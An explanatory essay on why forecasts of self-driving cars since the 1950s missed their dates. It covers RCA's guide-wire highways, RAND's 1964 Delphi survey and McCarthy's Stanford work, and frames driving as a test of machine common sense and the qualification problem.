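# Self-driving cars as a test of common sense: the forecasts since the 1960s and what the delays show

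## What driving requires beyond steering and braking

A self-driving car does some or all of the driving itself, using sensors to detect the road and software to choose a path and a speed. Engineers have forecast such cars since the late 1950s, and most of the dates they gave passed without them. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American and Chinese cities, so the forecasters were mostly wrong about how long the technology would take. One common explanation for the delay is that driving requires common sense, which computers have been slow to acquire. Money, law, computing power and the very high reliability that people expect of a car could also account for a good part of it.

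An ordinary street shows what the explanation is about. A delivery van stands double-parked on a road with one lane each way, its hazard lights flashing. A solid line runs down the centre. A driver coming the other way slows down and waves. Most people would pull out round the van, raise a hand in thanks and forget the whole thing within a minute. To do so they would have worked out roughly the following:

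- The van is not waiting in a queue. Its driver has gone into a building and may be some time, so there is no point in sitting behind it.
- The driver could come back at any moment, quite possibly by stepping out from behind the van.
- A solid line means no crossing, but its purpose is to stop people overtaking, and holding up a street all afternoon behind a parked van does nothing for that purpose. Many traffic codes make an exception for a stationary obstruction.
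- The oncoming driver has slowed in order to let someone through. Her wave is an offer to the car behind the van and not a greeting to a friend on the pavement.
- The offer lasts a few seconds, and she can only speak for herself. A cyclist coming up beside her has agreed to nothing.

The scene requires three skills. *Reading intentions* means estimating what other road users are about to do, including how they will respond to one's own car. *Sensing context* means recognizing the kind of situation, such as a parked van, a funeral procession, or a street that firefighters have closed. *Following rules with their exceptions* means keeping to a rule by default and knowing when circumstances override it. Logicians call such rules defeasible.

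All three are different from seeing the road and controlling the car. In a traditional design, perception software turns the output of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and control software turns a chosen path into movements of the wheel and brakes. Suppose both work perfectly, and the list contains a stationary van twenty metres ahead, a continuous white line and an oncoming car that is slowing down. A van at the back of a queue for a red light would produce the same entry, but the car should wait behind it. An oncoming car also slows down when its driver is about to turn across the road into a driveway. The entry for the white line is the same whether or not a van blocks the lane.

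The boundary is somewhat blurred. A camera can detect hazard lights, and software that takes account of them can partly distinguish a parked van from one queuing in traffic. The skills also depend on each other, since crossing the centre line to pass a parked van is sensible only if the oncoming driver is giving way.

### Common sense as a research problem

In driving, common sense is the everyday knowledge and judgement that lets a person handle an ordinary but unrehearsed situation sensibly. AI researchers began with a narrower idea. *Programs with Common Sense* (1959) was written by John McCarthy, a founder of AI who later proposed a computer-controlled car. He observed that programmers were making progress on problems that demand high intelligence in people, but no program could yet do some verbal reasoning that almost anybody can do. He proposed the "advice taker", a program that a person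 could improve by telling it facts, with little or no knowledge of its inner workings. By his definition, a program has common sense if it can work out, without prompting, a "sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" from what people tell it and what it already knows.

The worked example in McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* happens to involve a car. A man at his desk at home wants to get to the airport, and the program should conclude that he must first walk to his car. In the discussion printed with the paper, the philosopher and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was scathing. He asked whether it might be cheaper to call a taxi, and said the answer surely depends on the time, the distance, the speed of the car and thousands of other things. He also asked how a machine with millions of facts in its memory would pick out the few that bear on the problem. McCarthy replied that he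 had meant the example as an aid to thinking about kinds of reasoning, not as a practical problem. He granted that a useful model would have to be more complex, but held that the conceptual difficulties already arise in the small case and that whoever solved them there could easily enlarge the model.

Bar-Hillel's complaint persisted, and in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) McCarthy named one part of it the *qualification problem*. People know that a boat will take them across a river. As a strict rule this is false, because the boat may have a leak or no oars, and someone can always think of another problem. A program needs a rule that the boat will get across unless something prevents it, without relying on a fixed list of what might prevent it.

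The best-known version of the problem concerns a car. Ginsberg and Smith write in *Reasoning About Action II* that turning the key starts the engine, provided that there is fuel in the tank, the battery is connected, the wiring is intact and there is no potato in the tailpipe. (They credit the potato to McCarthy, though the 1977 passage that names the problem mentions only the boat.) They identify three difficulties: a program's language may be unable to express some of the conditions, the list may be too long to write down, and even a complete list may take too long to check every time someone wants to use the car. Even a full check would not be enough, because the tailpipe could become blocked while the driver is walking round to the door, as Thielscher points out in *The Qualification Problem*. A reasonable agent therefore assumes that the tailpipe is clear until something suggests otherwise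 or the engine fails to start.

Driving relies mostly on assumptions that have exceptions. A green light means go, unless an ambulance is coming through, a police officer has a hand up, or the road ahead is flooded. Drivers don't check for all of these exceptions, and nobody could list the rest.

### Two ways of handling exceptions

One response is to write the exceptions into the logic. McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, used a catch-all condition, "abnormal". A bird can fly unless it is abnormal in the relevant respect. Penguins are abnormal in that respect, so the rule does not apply to them, and a further rule states that they cannot fly unless they are abnormal in another way. The program assumes as little abnormality as the facts allow. The rule about the solid line can be written the same way. A driver stays on her own side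 unless something is abnormal, such as a blocked lane. Even then, an oncoming car is a reason to stay put, unless its driver stops and waves.

The approach is useful because an engineer can add an exception without rewriting the original rule, but it does not supply the exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* notes that exceptions can go on endlessly once one admits far-fetched circumstances, and that some logics of this family do not even ensure that the more specific rule overrides the more general one.

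Ginsberg and Smith found a subtler difficulty that seems more important for driving. Suppose a program contains the fact that an engine cannot run with a blocked exhaust, and someone turns the key with a potato in the tailpipe. That fact alone does not determine whether the engine stays dead or the potato shoots out. Similarly, two cars cannot occupy the same gap beside the van, but geometry does not determine which one will stop, because that depends on the other driver.

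In his 1977 paper, McCarthy wrote that a robot can often treat other people as machines with known responses, as a customer treats a shop clerk who will hand over goods for their price. In other cases, the robot has to work out what people want and put itself in their place. Much of driving requires only the first approach, since cars mostly keep to their lanes and stop at red lights, but dealing with the waving driver requires the second.

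Another response, proposed by Tenenberg and Weber (1992) in *A Statistical Solution to the Qualification Problem*, is to replace the yes-or-no default with a frequency. In their illustration, the car starts 95 per cent of the time when someone turns the key, 70 per cent of the time if the weather is cold, and 90 per cent if it is cold and the antifreeze is extra strong. The program uses the most specific figure that is still informative. The 95 per cent already takes account of every obstacle, including those nobody has thought of, because dead batteries, potatoes in the tailpipe and all other causes of failure together make up the remaining 5 per cent. Frequencies also avoid a mistake that can arise with defaults. A program that assumes on each occasion that the car will start can combine these assumptions and conclude that it always starts. With frequencies, the chance of two successful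 starts in a row is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent, if the two are independent, and it falls further with each additional start.

Modern driving software learns much of what it does from recorded examples, which makes it closer in that respect to Tenenberg and Weber than to McCarthy. The weakness of this approach is that estimating how often something happens requires recorded cases. There are plenty of records of cars passing parked vans, but there may be none of a car passing one while the oncoming driver waves with one hand and looks down at a phone in the other.

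### Edge cases and the long tail

In the car industry, an *edge case* is a rare situation that a system's designers or training data did not cover. The *long tail* is the large number of kinds of situation that are each rare but common together, so a fleet that drives enough miles will keep encountering them.

Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that general-purpose vision software copes fairly well with perceptual edge cases, such as someone walking down the street with a disco ball. He finds edge cases that depend on human behaviour harder because they require reasoning. He also thinks it is hopeless to try to collect every edge case, since new ones keep appearing. A sixteen-year-old who has just finished driving lessons has seen very little, but she can reason her way through a situation she has never met.

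Olson has a product to sell, but he has a point about how much a driver can do with little experience. His comparison doesn't extend to safety, because new teenage drivers crash much more often than experienced ones. Russell Ong, who works for the data-labelling company iMerit, told Tech Brew that many executives would be comfortable with a commercial system that reached 99.9 per cent, but that traditional carmakers have learned the bar is closer to 99.997. He did not specify what the percentages measure, but the higher figure allows about one failure for every thirty-three that the lower one allows.

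### Local, broad and extreme generalisation

Olson admires the teenager's capacity for *generalisation*, which means performing well in situations that differ from those a system was built for or trained on. Chollet (2019) distinguishes degrees of it in *On the Measure of Intelligence*.

Local generalisation is the ability to handle new instances of a familiar task, given plenty of examples. Chollet's illustration is a program that can tell cats from dogs in new photographs. A driving equivalent would be recognising a stop sign on an unfamiliar corner. Broad generalisation is the ability to handle a whole category of tasks and surroundings without further human help, including situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen. Extreme generalisation is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything encountered before. In 2019 Chollet regarded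 living things as the only example of a system with this ability.

His examples of broad generalisation are a domestic robot that can walk into a strange kitchen and make a cup of coffee, and a "level 5" self-driving car, one that can drive anywhere a person could. So on his account a car could drive everywhere without anything like the full range of human intelligence. A car below level 5 that keeps to streets its makers have mapped and driven many times can get further with local generalisation, though people on those streets can still do unexpected things.

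Chollet also distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are new to its developers as well, which makes the evidence from real cars harder to interpret. If engineers see their cars get stuck behind parked vans and write a rule for parked vans, the next car may get past one because of that rule. He argues that developers can give a system skill at a task through enough built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence. A long record of safe driving is therefore direct evidence that a car drives safely, but only indirect evidence that it generalises. Crashes are likewise only indirect evidence that it doesn't, since human drivers generalise very well and still crash.

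### Levels, operating domains and remote assistance

"Level 5" comes from a scale that SAE International, an engineering standards body, published in 2014. The levels of automation describe how a person and a system divide responsibility, not how well the car drives. At level 0 the person does everything. At level 1 the system helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 with both, but the person must watch the road throughout. A level 3 system monitors the road under certain conditions, and the person must take over when alerted. Level 4 needs no driver within set limits, and level 5 has no such limits.

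A system's *operating domain* (the trade term is "operational design domain") is the set of places, roads, speeds and weather in which it is designed to drive. A narrow domain avoids many hard situations, but the system still needs judgement to detect when it is leaving the domain. For example, a clear motorway can turn into roadworks with a worker directing traffic by hand. McCarthy complained that expert systems, programs that embody a specialist's knowledge of one field, were "brittle" because they lacked common sense. He said they were hard to extend beyond their designers' original scope and usually failed to recognise their own limitations. In a car at level 3 or 4, failing to recognise those limitations is a safety problem.

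Many driverless cars, meaning cars on public roads with nobody inside responsible for driving, also have *remote assistance*. People at a distance respond to queries from the software or suggest a path, but don't steer the car directly. Behind the double-parked van, the software might stop the car and send a query, and a person might confirm that it is all right to cross the line. This arrangement is sensible, but an onlooker who watches the car pull out cannot tell whether the software or a person supplied the common sense.

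Whether an old forecast was correct depends on which level and operating domain the forecaster had in mind. The forecast "self-driving cars by 2020" came true at level 4 within a limited operating domain. In that year Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was offering the public rides with nobody at the wheel in part of the Phoenix area in Arizona. The forecast was false at level 5, which no car has reached as of 2026. A higher level does not necessarily mean a car can be used in more places. Tesla has sold a system under the name "Full Self-Driving" that drivers can use on all kinds of road, but it is a level 2 system, which they must supervise the whole time.

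## Highways with guide wires: the forecasts of 1957 to 1975

The engineers who worked on self-driving cars in the 1950s chose a very narrow operating domain, one motorway lane with a cable buried down the middle. In this guide-wire system, the car steers by the cable, and circuits in the road stop it from hitting the car ahead. Automated highways had already appeared in General Motors' Futurama ride at the 1939 World's Fair in New York, where visitors in moving chairs toured a scale model of the world of 1960 (Weber, 2014, *Where to?*).

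A small team at RCA, the Radio Corporation of America, built working equipment. The television pioneer Vladimir Zworykin led the team, which included Leslie Flory. In *Electronic Control of Motor Vehicles on the Highway*, Zworykin and Flory begin with the hundred or more people dying on American roads every day. They thought better highways were making matters worse in one respect, because a road with no crossings had reduced the driver "essentially to an automaton", who held a lane and a speed and was liable to grow careless or fall asleep. They reasoned that if turnpike driving was this mechanical, a machine might as well do it.

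### How the system worked

Steering needed a cable in the road and a pair of coils on the car:

1. The cable carries a high-frequency alternating current, which surrounds it with a changing magnetic field.
2. A pick-up coil on each side of the car turns that field into an electrical signal.
3. A receiver sets the two signals against each other. When the car is centred over the cable they cancel, and the car goes straight on.
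4. If the car drifts to the right, the left coil moves closer to the cable and the right coil moves away. One signal grows and the other shrinks.
5. The difference between them drives the power steering, which turns the wheels to the left until the signals balance again.

Even a small drift makes the coils' signals differ noticeably, because the field around a long wire falls off in inverse proportion to distance. If the coils sit 75 centimetres either side of the car's centre line and the car drifts 10 centimetres to the right, the left coil is 65 centimetres from the cable and the right one 85, so the left signal is about 30 per cent stronger (ignoring the height of the coils above the road). A mechanism that turned the wheels purely in proportion to this difference would tend to overshoot, because the car would still be pointing left when it got back to the cable, and it would weave down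 the road. Zworykin and Flory therefore specified "properly stabilized" controls, which they expected to prevent wavering.

Keeping a safe distance was harder than steering. Flory explained why in a lecture to Britain's Road Research Laboratory in July 1960, which The Engineer reported. Steering involves only a car and a cable, but avoiding a collision also depends on the car in front, which may be an old model with no electronics, so the car behind cannot count on a signal from it. Flory concluded that the road would have to detect the car in front and send out the warning.

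RCA did this with car-sized rectangular loops of wire, laid one after another along the lane, each with a detector beside the road. A car passing over a loop changed the loop's inductance (the property that governs how it responds to a changing current). The detector registered the change and switched on an antenna that ran back under the road behind the loop. A moving car thus trailed a radio signal, which the engineers called a "flying tail". When an equipped car entered the flying tail of the car ahead, its receiver eased off the accelerator or applied the brakes.

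Zworykin and Flory list several ways to set the length of the tail. The antennas could stay on for a fixed time after a car passed, so a faster car would leave a longer tail. Two seconds would give 40 metres at 20 metres per second and 60 metres at 30. The receiver could become more sensitive as its own car went faster, and how fast the signal grew would show how quickly the gap was closing. The highway's operators could also lengthen every tail in bad conditions.

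All the equipment that detected other traffic was in the road. The car used only its distance off centre and the strength of the tail signal it was receiving. It had no camera, map or list of nearby objects.

### The demonstrations at Lincoln and Princeton

RCA first tried the principle in 1953 with a miniature car and wires on a laboratory floor. Mechanix Illustrated's *Electronic Highway of the Future* reprints RCA's account of what followed, from its house magazine of January 1958. A traffic engineer in the Nebraska Department of Roads saw a feature about the car in *Collier's*, and the department asked RCA for equipment. The department buried a first loop in September 1954 and then eight more, to compare wires and depths. When it built a new junction outside Lincoln, it laid the wiring along with the pavement.

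On 10 October 1957 nearly a hundred highway officials, car-industry representatives and journalists came to see the result. The test strip was 400 feet long according to the magazine and 300 according to Zworykin and Flory. General Motors had supplied two standard cars. Lamps beside the road lit up one by one as a car went past, and a buzzer warned a driver who followed too closely. The guidance cable also worked, but it was not connected to the steering, so no car drove itself in the most famous test of an automatic highway. When a car left the centre of the lane, a needle moved on a meter and the driver turned the wheel.

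The detectors worked well. L. N. Ress, Nebraska's state engineer, wrote the second half of Zworykin and Flory's paper, where he reports that the system counted 41,039 vehicles over 101 days of winter weather. Its accuracy was 97.1 per cent measured against an ordinary rubber-hose counter, even though a badly balanced circuit had cut its sensitivity by more than half. Ress soon used the loops to operate the junction's traffic lights, a job that buried loops still do in many places.

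The magazine's picture of the future went much further. A motorist would press a button marked "Electronic Drive" and then read, talk or catch up on office work for several hundred miles. The radio would announce the exit, and the motorist would switch back to manual control and drive off the motorway. On today's scale that would be level 3 or 4, depending on whether the motorist had to be ready to take over before the exit. Mechanix Illustrated gives no dates, but it puts roadside warning lights first, then signals on the dashboard, and finally automatic steering and braking.

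On 5 June 1960, RCA let reporters at its laboratories in Princeton, New Jersey, try full-sized cars that controlled themselves. Accounts of the event give 1975 as the expected year for commercial use. George Brown, RCA's vice-president for research and engineering, wrote a few years later that the cars ran on a single lane under complete control, even with ordinary cars in the same lane.

In *Comments on an Electronic Highway*, Brown said that the equipment could be installed in any highway and any vehicle immediately, but that progress would be slow because there were so many miles of existing road and so many unequipped cars. He said explicitly that he was not proposing to adopt full automation right away. He asked for five miles of highway with one equipped lane in each direction, where testing could begin about a year after approval. RCA had sent a preliminary proposal for such a road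 to the US Department of Commerce.

### Other guided cars of the 1960s

General Motors ran a parallel publicity effort with its Firebirds, experimental cars it showed in the 1950s and 1960s. It promised that an electronic guidance system would carry the car along an automatic highway while the driver relaxed. In 1960, a laboratory at Ohio State University began a project on driverless cars that took instructions from devices in the roadway. The laboratory's head, Robert Cosgriff, reportedly said in 1966 that the system could be ready for a public road in fifteen years, but this is unconfirmed.

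Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a rail instead of a cable. Science News' *Self-driving cars are not a thing of the past* cites a July 1964 report on their "Commucar", a small electric car that a commuter could drive and park anywhere. On special 60-mile-an-hour roads, it would extend an arm to an electrified roadside rail, which would power the car and steer it through junctions.

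The British tests produced the most impressive driving. During the 1960s the Road Research Laboratory ran a Citroën DS over magnetic cables on a test track at 80 miles an hour, and it held its speed and line in any weather. The researchers' cost-benefit analyses suggested that fitting the system to British motorways would raise their capacity by at least half, prevent about 40 per cent of accidents and pay for itself by the end of the century. Work continued into the 1970s, but despite these forecasts the laboratory lost its funding for the project by the middle of the decade.

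By then automated highways had become common in accounts of the future. *The Futurists*, Time's 1966 essay about life in 2000, reported that none of the forecasters had a good solution to traffic, though they were counting on automated highways, possibly underground.

### RAND's survey of experts

The most systematic forecast of the period came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) used the Delphi technique. This replaces a meeting of experts with a series of questionnaires, so that nobody yields to a persuasive speaker or defends an opinion just because he has stated it in public. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least once, half of them RAND staff or consultants. Six panels, on subjects from population to weapons, each received four questionnaires about two months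 apart.

Panel members first suggested developments they thought likely, then estimated the chance that each would happen in each of several periods. From these estimates, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each member gave a development an even chance of happening. They reported the median of those years and the quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers. In later rounds, the panel saw the group's view so far. Those who disagreed could explain why, and everyone could revise their estimates.

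One of the automation panel's items was "automated highways and adaptive automobile autopilots". Gordon and Helmer show its date only as a bar on a chart, with no figure in the text. Secondary accounts put the median at 2002. That is plausible, because the chart lists items in order of their median dates and places the highways between a machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests (median 1990, quartiles 1984 and 2000) and a direct link between the human brain and a computer (median 2010). Gordon and Helmer found that for an event with a median date of 2000, the quartiles would on average fall at about 1988 and 2024. With disagreement that wide, the panel was far from promising automated highways for 1975.

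The panel may have given automated highways a later date than a machine that could pass an IQ test because of the time it takes to dig up roads and build the highways. The IQ item required only that one such machine be available. The dates therefore don't quite show that the panel thought driving was harder than passing an IQ test, which would have been a perceptive view in 1964.

The wording also makes the forecast hard to mark right or wrong. An automated highway and an adaptive autopilot are different inventions, and a panel member could have had either or both in mind. Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for a single date for something that was bound to happen gradually. Rewording could make a large difference, as it did with the IQ item, which began as a question about computers becoming the most significant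 intelligence on earth and only later became a test that someone could set.

The feedback brought opinions closer together. On repeated questions, the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original size, though in the automation panel it shrank only to about three-quarters. This did not necessarily make the answers more accurate. In a retrospective for RAND, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) credits the survey with correctly predicting artificial organs, oral contraception and automatic translation. But the experts expected world population to reach 8 billion only by about 2100, and it was already 7.8 billion when she wrote.

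| Forecaster | Year of forecast | What was to come, and when | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCA | 1960 | Commercial guide-wire system by 1975 | It never went on sale |
| Gordon and Helmer's automation panel | 1964 | Automated highways and adaptive autopilots, median between 1990 and 2010 | No network of automated highways; driverless taxis in part of the Phoenix area by 2020, with no guide wires |
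| Forecasters in Time | 1966 | Automated highways by 2000 | None in general use |
| Robert Cosgriff, Ohio State (unconfirmed) | 1966 | System ready for a public road by about 1981 | No public highway adopted it |

### Why the programmes ended

The roads were too expensive to build nationwide. Bunk's *The 100-Year History of Self-Driving Vehicles* puts the price at up to $200,000 per lane-mile. At that price, Brown's test road, with its ten lane-miles, would have cost at most two million dollars. But a complete system, according to Bunk, might have added more than 40 per cent to the cost of building the Interstate highways, which were already the largest public works project in American history.

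The system also needed both equipped cars and equipped roads, so neither the first buyer nor the first state to invest in it would have benefited right away. RCA engineers Zworykin and Flory saw this problem early. They thought the system would be practical only if it could be introduced in stages and work among ordinary traffic, so they emphasized warning lights along the road. These would show drivers in fog where the next car was as soon as they were installed, even if the drivers' own cars had no special equipment.

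This plan was sensible, but somebody would still have had to pay for the expensive part before it was of much use. Lamps and traffic counters are useful on their own, so a highway department could install them and stop there. They gave motorists no reason to buy pick-up coils, and gave states no reason to lay hundreds of miles of cable for the few motorists who had coils. Weber writes that the massive consensus needed to build such public infrastructure never came about.

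Motorists' demand for it was also weak, according to Bunk, and carmakers were doing well by selling powerful cars that people enjoyed driving. The British case shows that even a favourable calculation was not enough. The motorway system was calculated to pay for itself by the end of the century, but the money had to be spent at the start. The gain in capacity also depended on drivers equipping their cars, and a road laboratory could not make them do that.

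Later researchers did not all drop the idea. McCarthy objected to buried cables, but an American programme of the 1990s returned to automated highways.

### What the failure says about AI

We can learn very little about common sense from the guide-wire forecasts, because a guide-wire system hardly needs any. Weber calls these early schemes "more railroads than robots", a comparison their supporters would have accepted. In the discussion printed with Zworykin and Flory's paper, John O'Maha, a civil engineer at the State University of Iowa, cites railways, aircraft and above all the lift, which was by then completely automatic, as evidence that cars could be automated too. A lift is very safe without any judgement because it has a shaft to itself.

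O'Maha also stated the engineers' assumption that, given the conditions that govern a process, one can set up the equations and quickly produce a satisfactory controller. That is true, and a motorway lane with a cable in it has few such conditions. The qualification problem arises when nobody can list all the conditions. The guide-wire engineers dealt with it by choosing a road where most of the awkward conditions could not arise and leaving the rest to people.

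A car on a guided highway did not need the three skills that driving on an ordinary street requires. It did not have to read intentions, because everything in its lane was going the same way and it needed only the distance and speed of the car in front. It did not have to sense context, because it would receive a signal from the road about a stalled vehicle or a repair crew half a mile ahead. It rarely had to handle exceptions to rules, because the road had no crossings or oncoming traffic and the motorist took over again before the car reached ordinary streets. Behind the double-parked van with the solid line beside it, the same car would have stopped at the correct distance and stayed there until the van's driver came back.

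The design did not quite avoid the problem, for two reasons. First, detector loops respond to large pieces of metal, so they would not have registered a person or a fallen branch on the carriageway. O'Maha's rules for an automatic highway included never hitting a person, and the system could follow that rule only as long as people stayed off the road. Second, Zworykin and Flory insisted on mixed traffic. When an impatient driver in an ordinary car cuts into a gap, the loops detect him only once he is over them, but a good human driver has often seen it coming and already slowed down. Brown's cars did share a lane with ordinary ones on a test track at Princeton, but nobody ran the system for years on a busy public motorway to find out how much this weakness mattered.

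The programmes ended before questions like these could affect the outcome. The steering and spacing worked, at least on test tracks, but the programmes lacked money and a way to expand from the first mile of road to the ten-thousandth. So the missed date of 1975 should not be counted as a failed prediction about AI, and neither should Cosgriff's prediction, if he made it. The RAND item might count in part, since some of the panel may have imagined an autopilot that needed no help from the road.

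The choice to build special roads is better evidence about AI than the failure of those roads. According to Weber, engineers turned to them because making cars smart was so hard, and they had little chance to try the alternative. In their introduction to the Mechanix Illustrated text, the technology writer Melba Kurman and the roboticist Hod Lipson point out that the computers of the day were too big to fit in a car and too slow to process images while it moved.

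## John McCarthy's computer-controlled car and the Stanford Cart, 1968 to 1980

By the late 1960s John McCarthy was running the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. He accepted that computers were then too big to put in a car, but he thought they were already fast enough to drive one. He argued in *Computer Controlled Cars* (1971) that a computer could steer on unaltered roads by television cameras, using the same visual information as a human driver. He called the result an "automatic chauffeur".

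Sources date *Computer Controlled Cars* to 1968 or 1969, and McCarthy later mentioned a 1970 version. The safest guide to what he forecast is a computer file from August 1971. The web version mixes the old text with comments he added in square brackets in the 1990s. In one of them he notes that machines 200 times faster than the computer he had specified were cheap in 1995. He also made unmarked changes. In 1971 he wrote that only testing could deal with inadequate driving methods, and on the web he added that their adequacy "can also be treated formally". The 1989 copy has neither the bracketed comments nor the added sentence, so he must have written them later.

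### What McCarthy promised and what he hedged

The owner would type in a destination, and could add commands such as stopping at a restaurant or going at emergency speed. Nobody in the car would need to know how to drive, and the car could travel empty. A husband could ride to work and send the car home for his wife, or a shop could load it with goods ordered by telephone. McCarthy set no limits on roads or weather, so on today's scale the chauffeur would be at or near level 5.

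McCarthy also argued that his car, unlike those designed to follow buried guide wires, would be useful to the first person who bought one, even if no one else did. He added that buried cables could not detect dogs, children, potholes or things that had fallen off trucks.

McCarthy had in mind a computer about as powerful as a PDP-10, the large Digital Equipment machine his laboratory used. A computer that could control a car would fill a van and cost $400,000 to $800,000. He expected the price to fall tenfold in ten years, and mass production to cut it by another factor of three. That would bring the price to $13,000 to $27,000 in about 1981, low enough for a luxury item. After another five to ten years, computer control might only double the price of a car. He called these figures guesses.

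Those dates apply only to the hardware. McCarthy thought that writing the driving programs would be the hardest task and would probably take the longest, and that the time needed was "very difficult to predict". He gave no date for a finished car, but he expected its software to be more complex than any program ever written and the development to cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

McCarthy revised the essay in March 1986, and *Computer Controlled Cars* (1986) makes it possible to compare his forecasts with his own later figures.

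| | 1971 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | A PDP-10 would do, but it is too big | Current "super-mini" computers would do, and some are small enough |
| Price of the computer | $400,000 to $800,000 | $20,000 to $50,000 |
| Reliability of the hardware | Must improve a thousandfold, which should take ten to fifteen years | The same |
| Driving programs | Timing "very difficult to predict" | The same |
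| Cost of development | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Several billion dollars |
| When the possibilities will be "much more obvious" | In five years | In fifteen years |

The price of the computer had fallen by a factor of sixteen to twenty in fifteen years. The guess of a tenfold drop each decade was somewhat too fast, but pretty good. McCarthy's estimate of the development cost had risen about tenfold over the same period, only partly because of inflation. He noted with regret that nobody had followed up the Stanford work.

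McCarthy considered visual pattern recognition the most intricate problem. He listed what the car would have to identify, including people, animals, traffic police, shadows, pieces of paper and cardboard boxes. He wrote only briefly about emergencies, saying that the car would need programs to recognise and deal with a variety of them, and that it would surely do this better than people because its attention would not lapse. He treated driving mostly as a matter of seeing, which is a little surprising because he had also written *Programs with Common Sense*.

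McCarthy conceded that computer-driven cars could not obey spoken instructions from police officers. He mentioned this under public acceptance, alongside the changes needed in the law, and proposed sending the orders digitally instead. The police would have needed special equipment, although the attraction of his design was that the car needed no help from its surroundings. Driverless cars still had trouble with police directions in 2026.

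### Twenty-five thousand car-years

McCarthy thought people would accept the car only if it cut annual road deaths in the United States to about a fifth, from 50,000 to 10,000 by his figures. He allowed for failures of the electronics to cause half of the remaining deaths. To prevent such deaths, the computer would check itself every tenth of a second, and a "dead man switch" would stop the car if the computer missed a check.

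McCarthy estimated that demonstrating a fivefold improvement would take about 25,000 car-years of testing. He did not show his working, but it can be roughly reconstructed. In 1971 about 4.5 people died for every 100 million miles driven on American roads, and a typical car covered about 10,000 miles a year.

- 25,000 car-years × 10,000 miles = 250 million miles
- Expected deaths with human drivers: 2.5 × 4.5 ≈ 11
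- Expected deaths with a car five times safer: 11 ÷ 5 ≈ 2

A test of that size could show that the car was safer than human drivers. If it were only as safe as they were, and fatal crashes happened independently, the chance of two deaths or fewer would be about one in a thousand. But the test is too small to show that the car was five times safer. A car only twice as safe as a human driver would still have two deaths or fewer about 8 per cent of the time. Even a test with no deaths would only show, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, that the car was at least a little under four times safer, and a car that was five times safer would have only about a one in ten chance of finishing with no deaths.

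A thousand cars in ordinary private use would need 25 years to complete the test. Five hundred cars driven 100,000 miles a year could complete it in five, but only without large changes to the software during that time, because the earlier miles would not show how safe the changed software was. Deaths per mile on American roads have since fallen by more than two-thirds, so modern estimates of the required mileage are higher.

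McCarthy saw that engineers might shorten the test by concentrating on the situations in which people make most of their fatal mistakes. But he also saw that a computer might make fatal mistakes in situations that people handle easily, and engineers can't concentrate on those until they find out what they are. He thought mathematical proofs might eventually eliminate ordinary programming errors, but could not make up for an inadequate method that had been programmed correctly.

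### Following a white line at 0.8 miles an hour

The vehicle available for this research, the Stanford Cart, looked like a tall card table on bicycle wheels. James Adams, a mechanical engineering student, built it in 1960 and 1961 to find out whether someone on Earth could steer a Moon rover by television (Earnest 2012, *Stanford Cart*). With a delay of two and a half seconds, the time a radio signal takes to travel to the Moon and back, he could not control it reliably above 0.2 miles an hour. Les Earnest, the AI laboratory's executive officer, came across the Cart in 1966. He recruited Rodney Schmidt, a doctoral student in electrical engineering, to put it under computer control, and McCarthy later took over the project.

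Schmidt (1971), in *A Study of the Real-Time Control of a Computer-Driven Vehicle*, assumed that nobody would modify the road, that each car would collect all the information it needed, and that it could run with nobody aboard. He saw little value in automating motorways while leaving other roads to human drivers. An acquaintance in industry had told him that if you have to pay someone to sit in the vehicle, he might as well do something useful.

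Schmidt divided driving into guidance (staying on a path), navigation (choosing paths) and avoiding incidents. He got guidance working on the actual vehicle. The Cart sent pictures by radio to the laboratory's computer, which went through this cycle about once a second:

1. The program searches two cuts across the picture for a bright band.
2. It checks some points between the two bands to make sure they belong to the same line.
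3. It works out how far the Cart is from the line and at what angle it is heading.
4. It combines the two errors into a steering command.
5. It predicts where the line will appear in the next picture, so that it has to search only a small area.

The steering rule was

*steering angle = a × (heading error) + b × (sideways error)*.

The heading term straightens the wheels as the Cart approaches the line, which prevents the overshoot that correcting only for distance from the line would cause. Large errors still needed a cap, because with *a* at 1 degree per degree and *b* at 5 degrees per foot, a Cart 10 feet off the line and pointing 10 degrees away from it would turn its wheels by 60 degrees and drive in a small circle.

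The Cart followed a white line at about 0.8 miles an hour. Earnest says this was considerably slower than the laboratory had hoped, and that the Cart needed a high-contrast line and controlled lighting. Hans Moravec, who later took over the vehicle, wrote in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980) that the program "worked occasionally". Schmidt took his performance data from a simulation because statistics on the real vehicle were hard to collect.

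The Cart usually lost the line because of shadows. A television camera of the time could handle a brightness range of about 60 to 1 within one picture, but a sunlit street can easily exceed 500 to 1. When the line disappeared, the program tried other brightness settings and other parts of the picture. Trying all the combinations took about ten seconds. Meanwhile, the Cart followed a queue of steering commands based on where the line ought to be, and it stopped when the queue was empty.

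### A box in the wind

Schmidt wrote a chapter arguing that computers would not be able to avoid incidents, but he did no experiments on the question. The laboratory published his thesis in the same month that McCarthy filed his essay.

Schmidt used "incident" to mean anything that requires action and that nobody could have anticipated when planning the journey. In his main example, a driver comes round a bend on a windy day and finds a large box in the road. Swerving hard could wreck the car, and so could hitting a box full of cement. If the box is blowing about like everything else, it is probably empty. If it stays put while other things move, it probably has something in it. If it is rocking violently in a light wind, there may be a child inside. Schmidt said he makes such a decision instantly and with no special effort.

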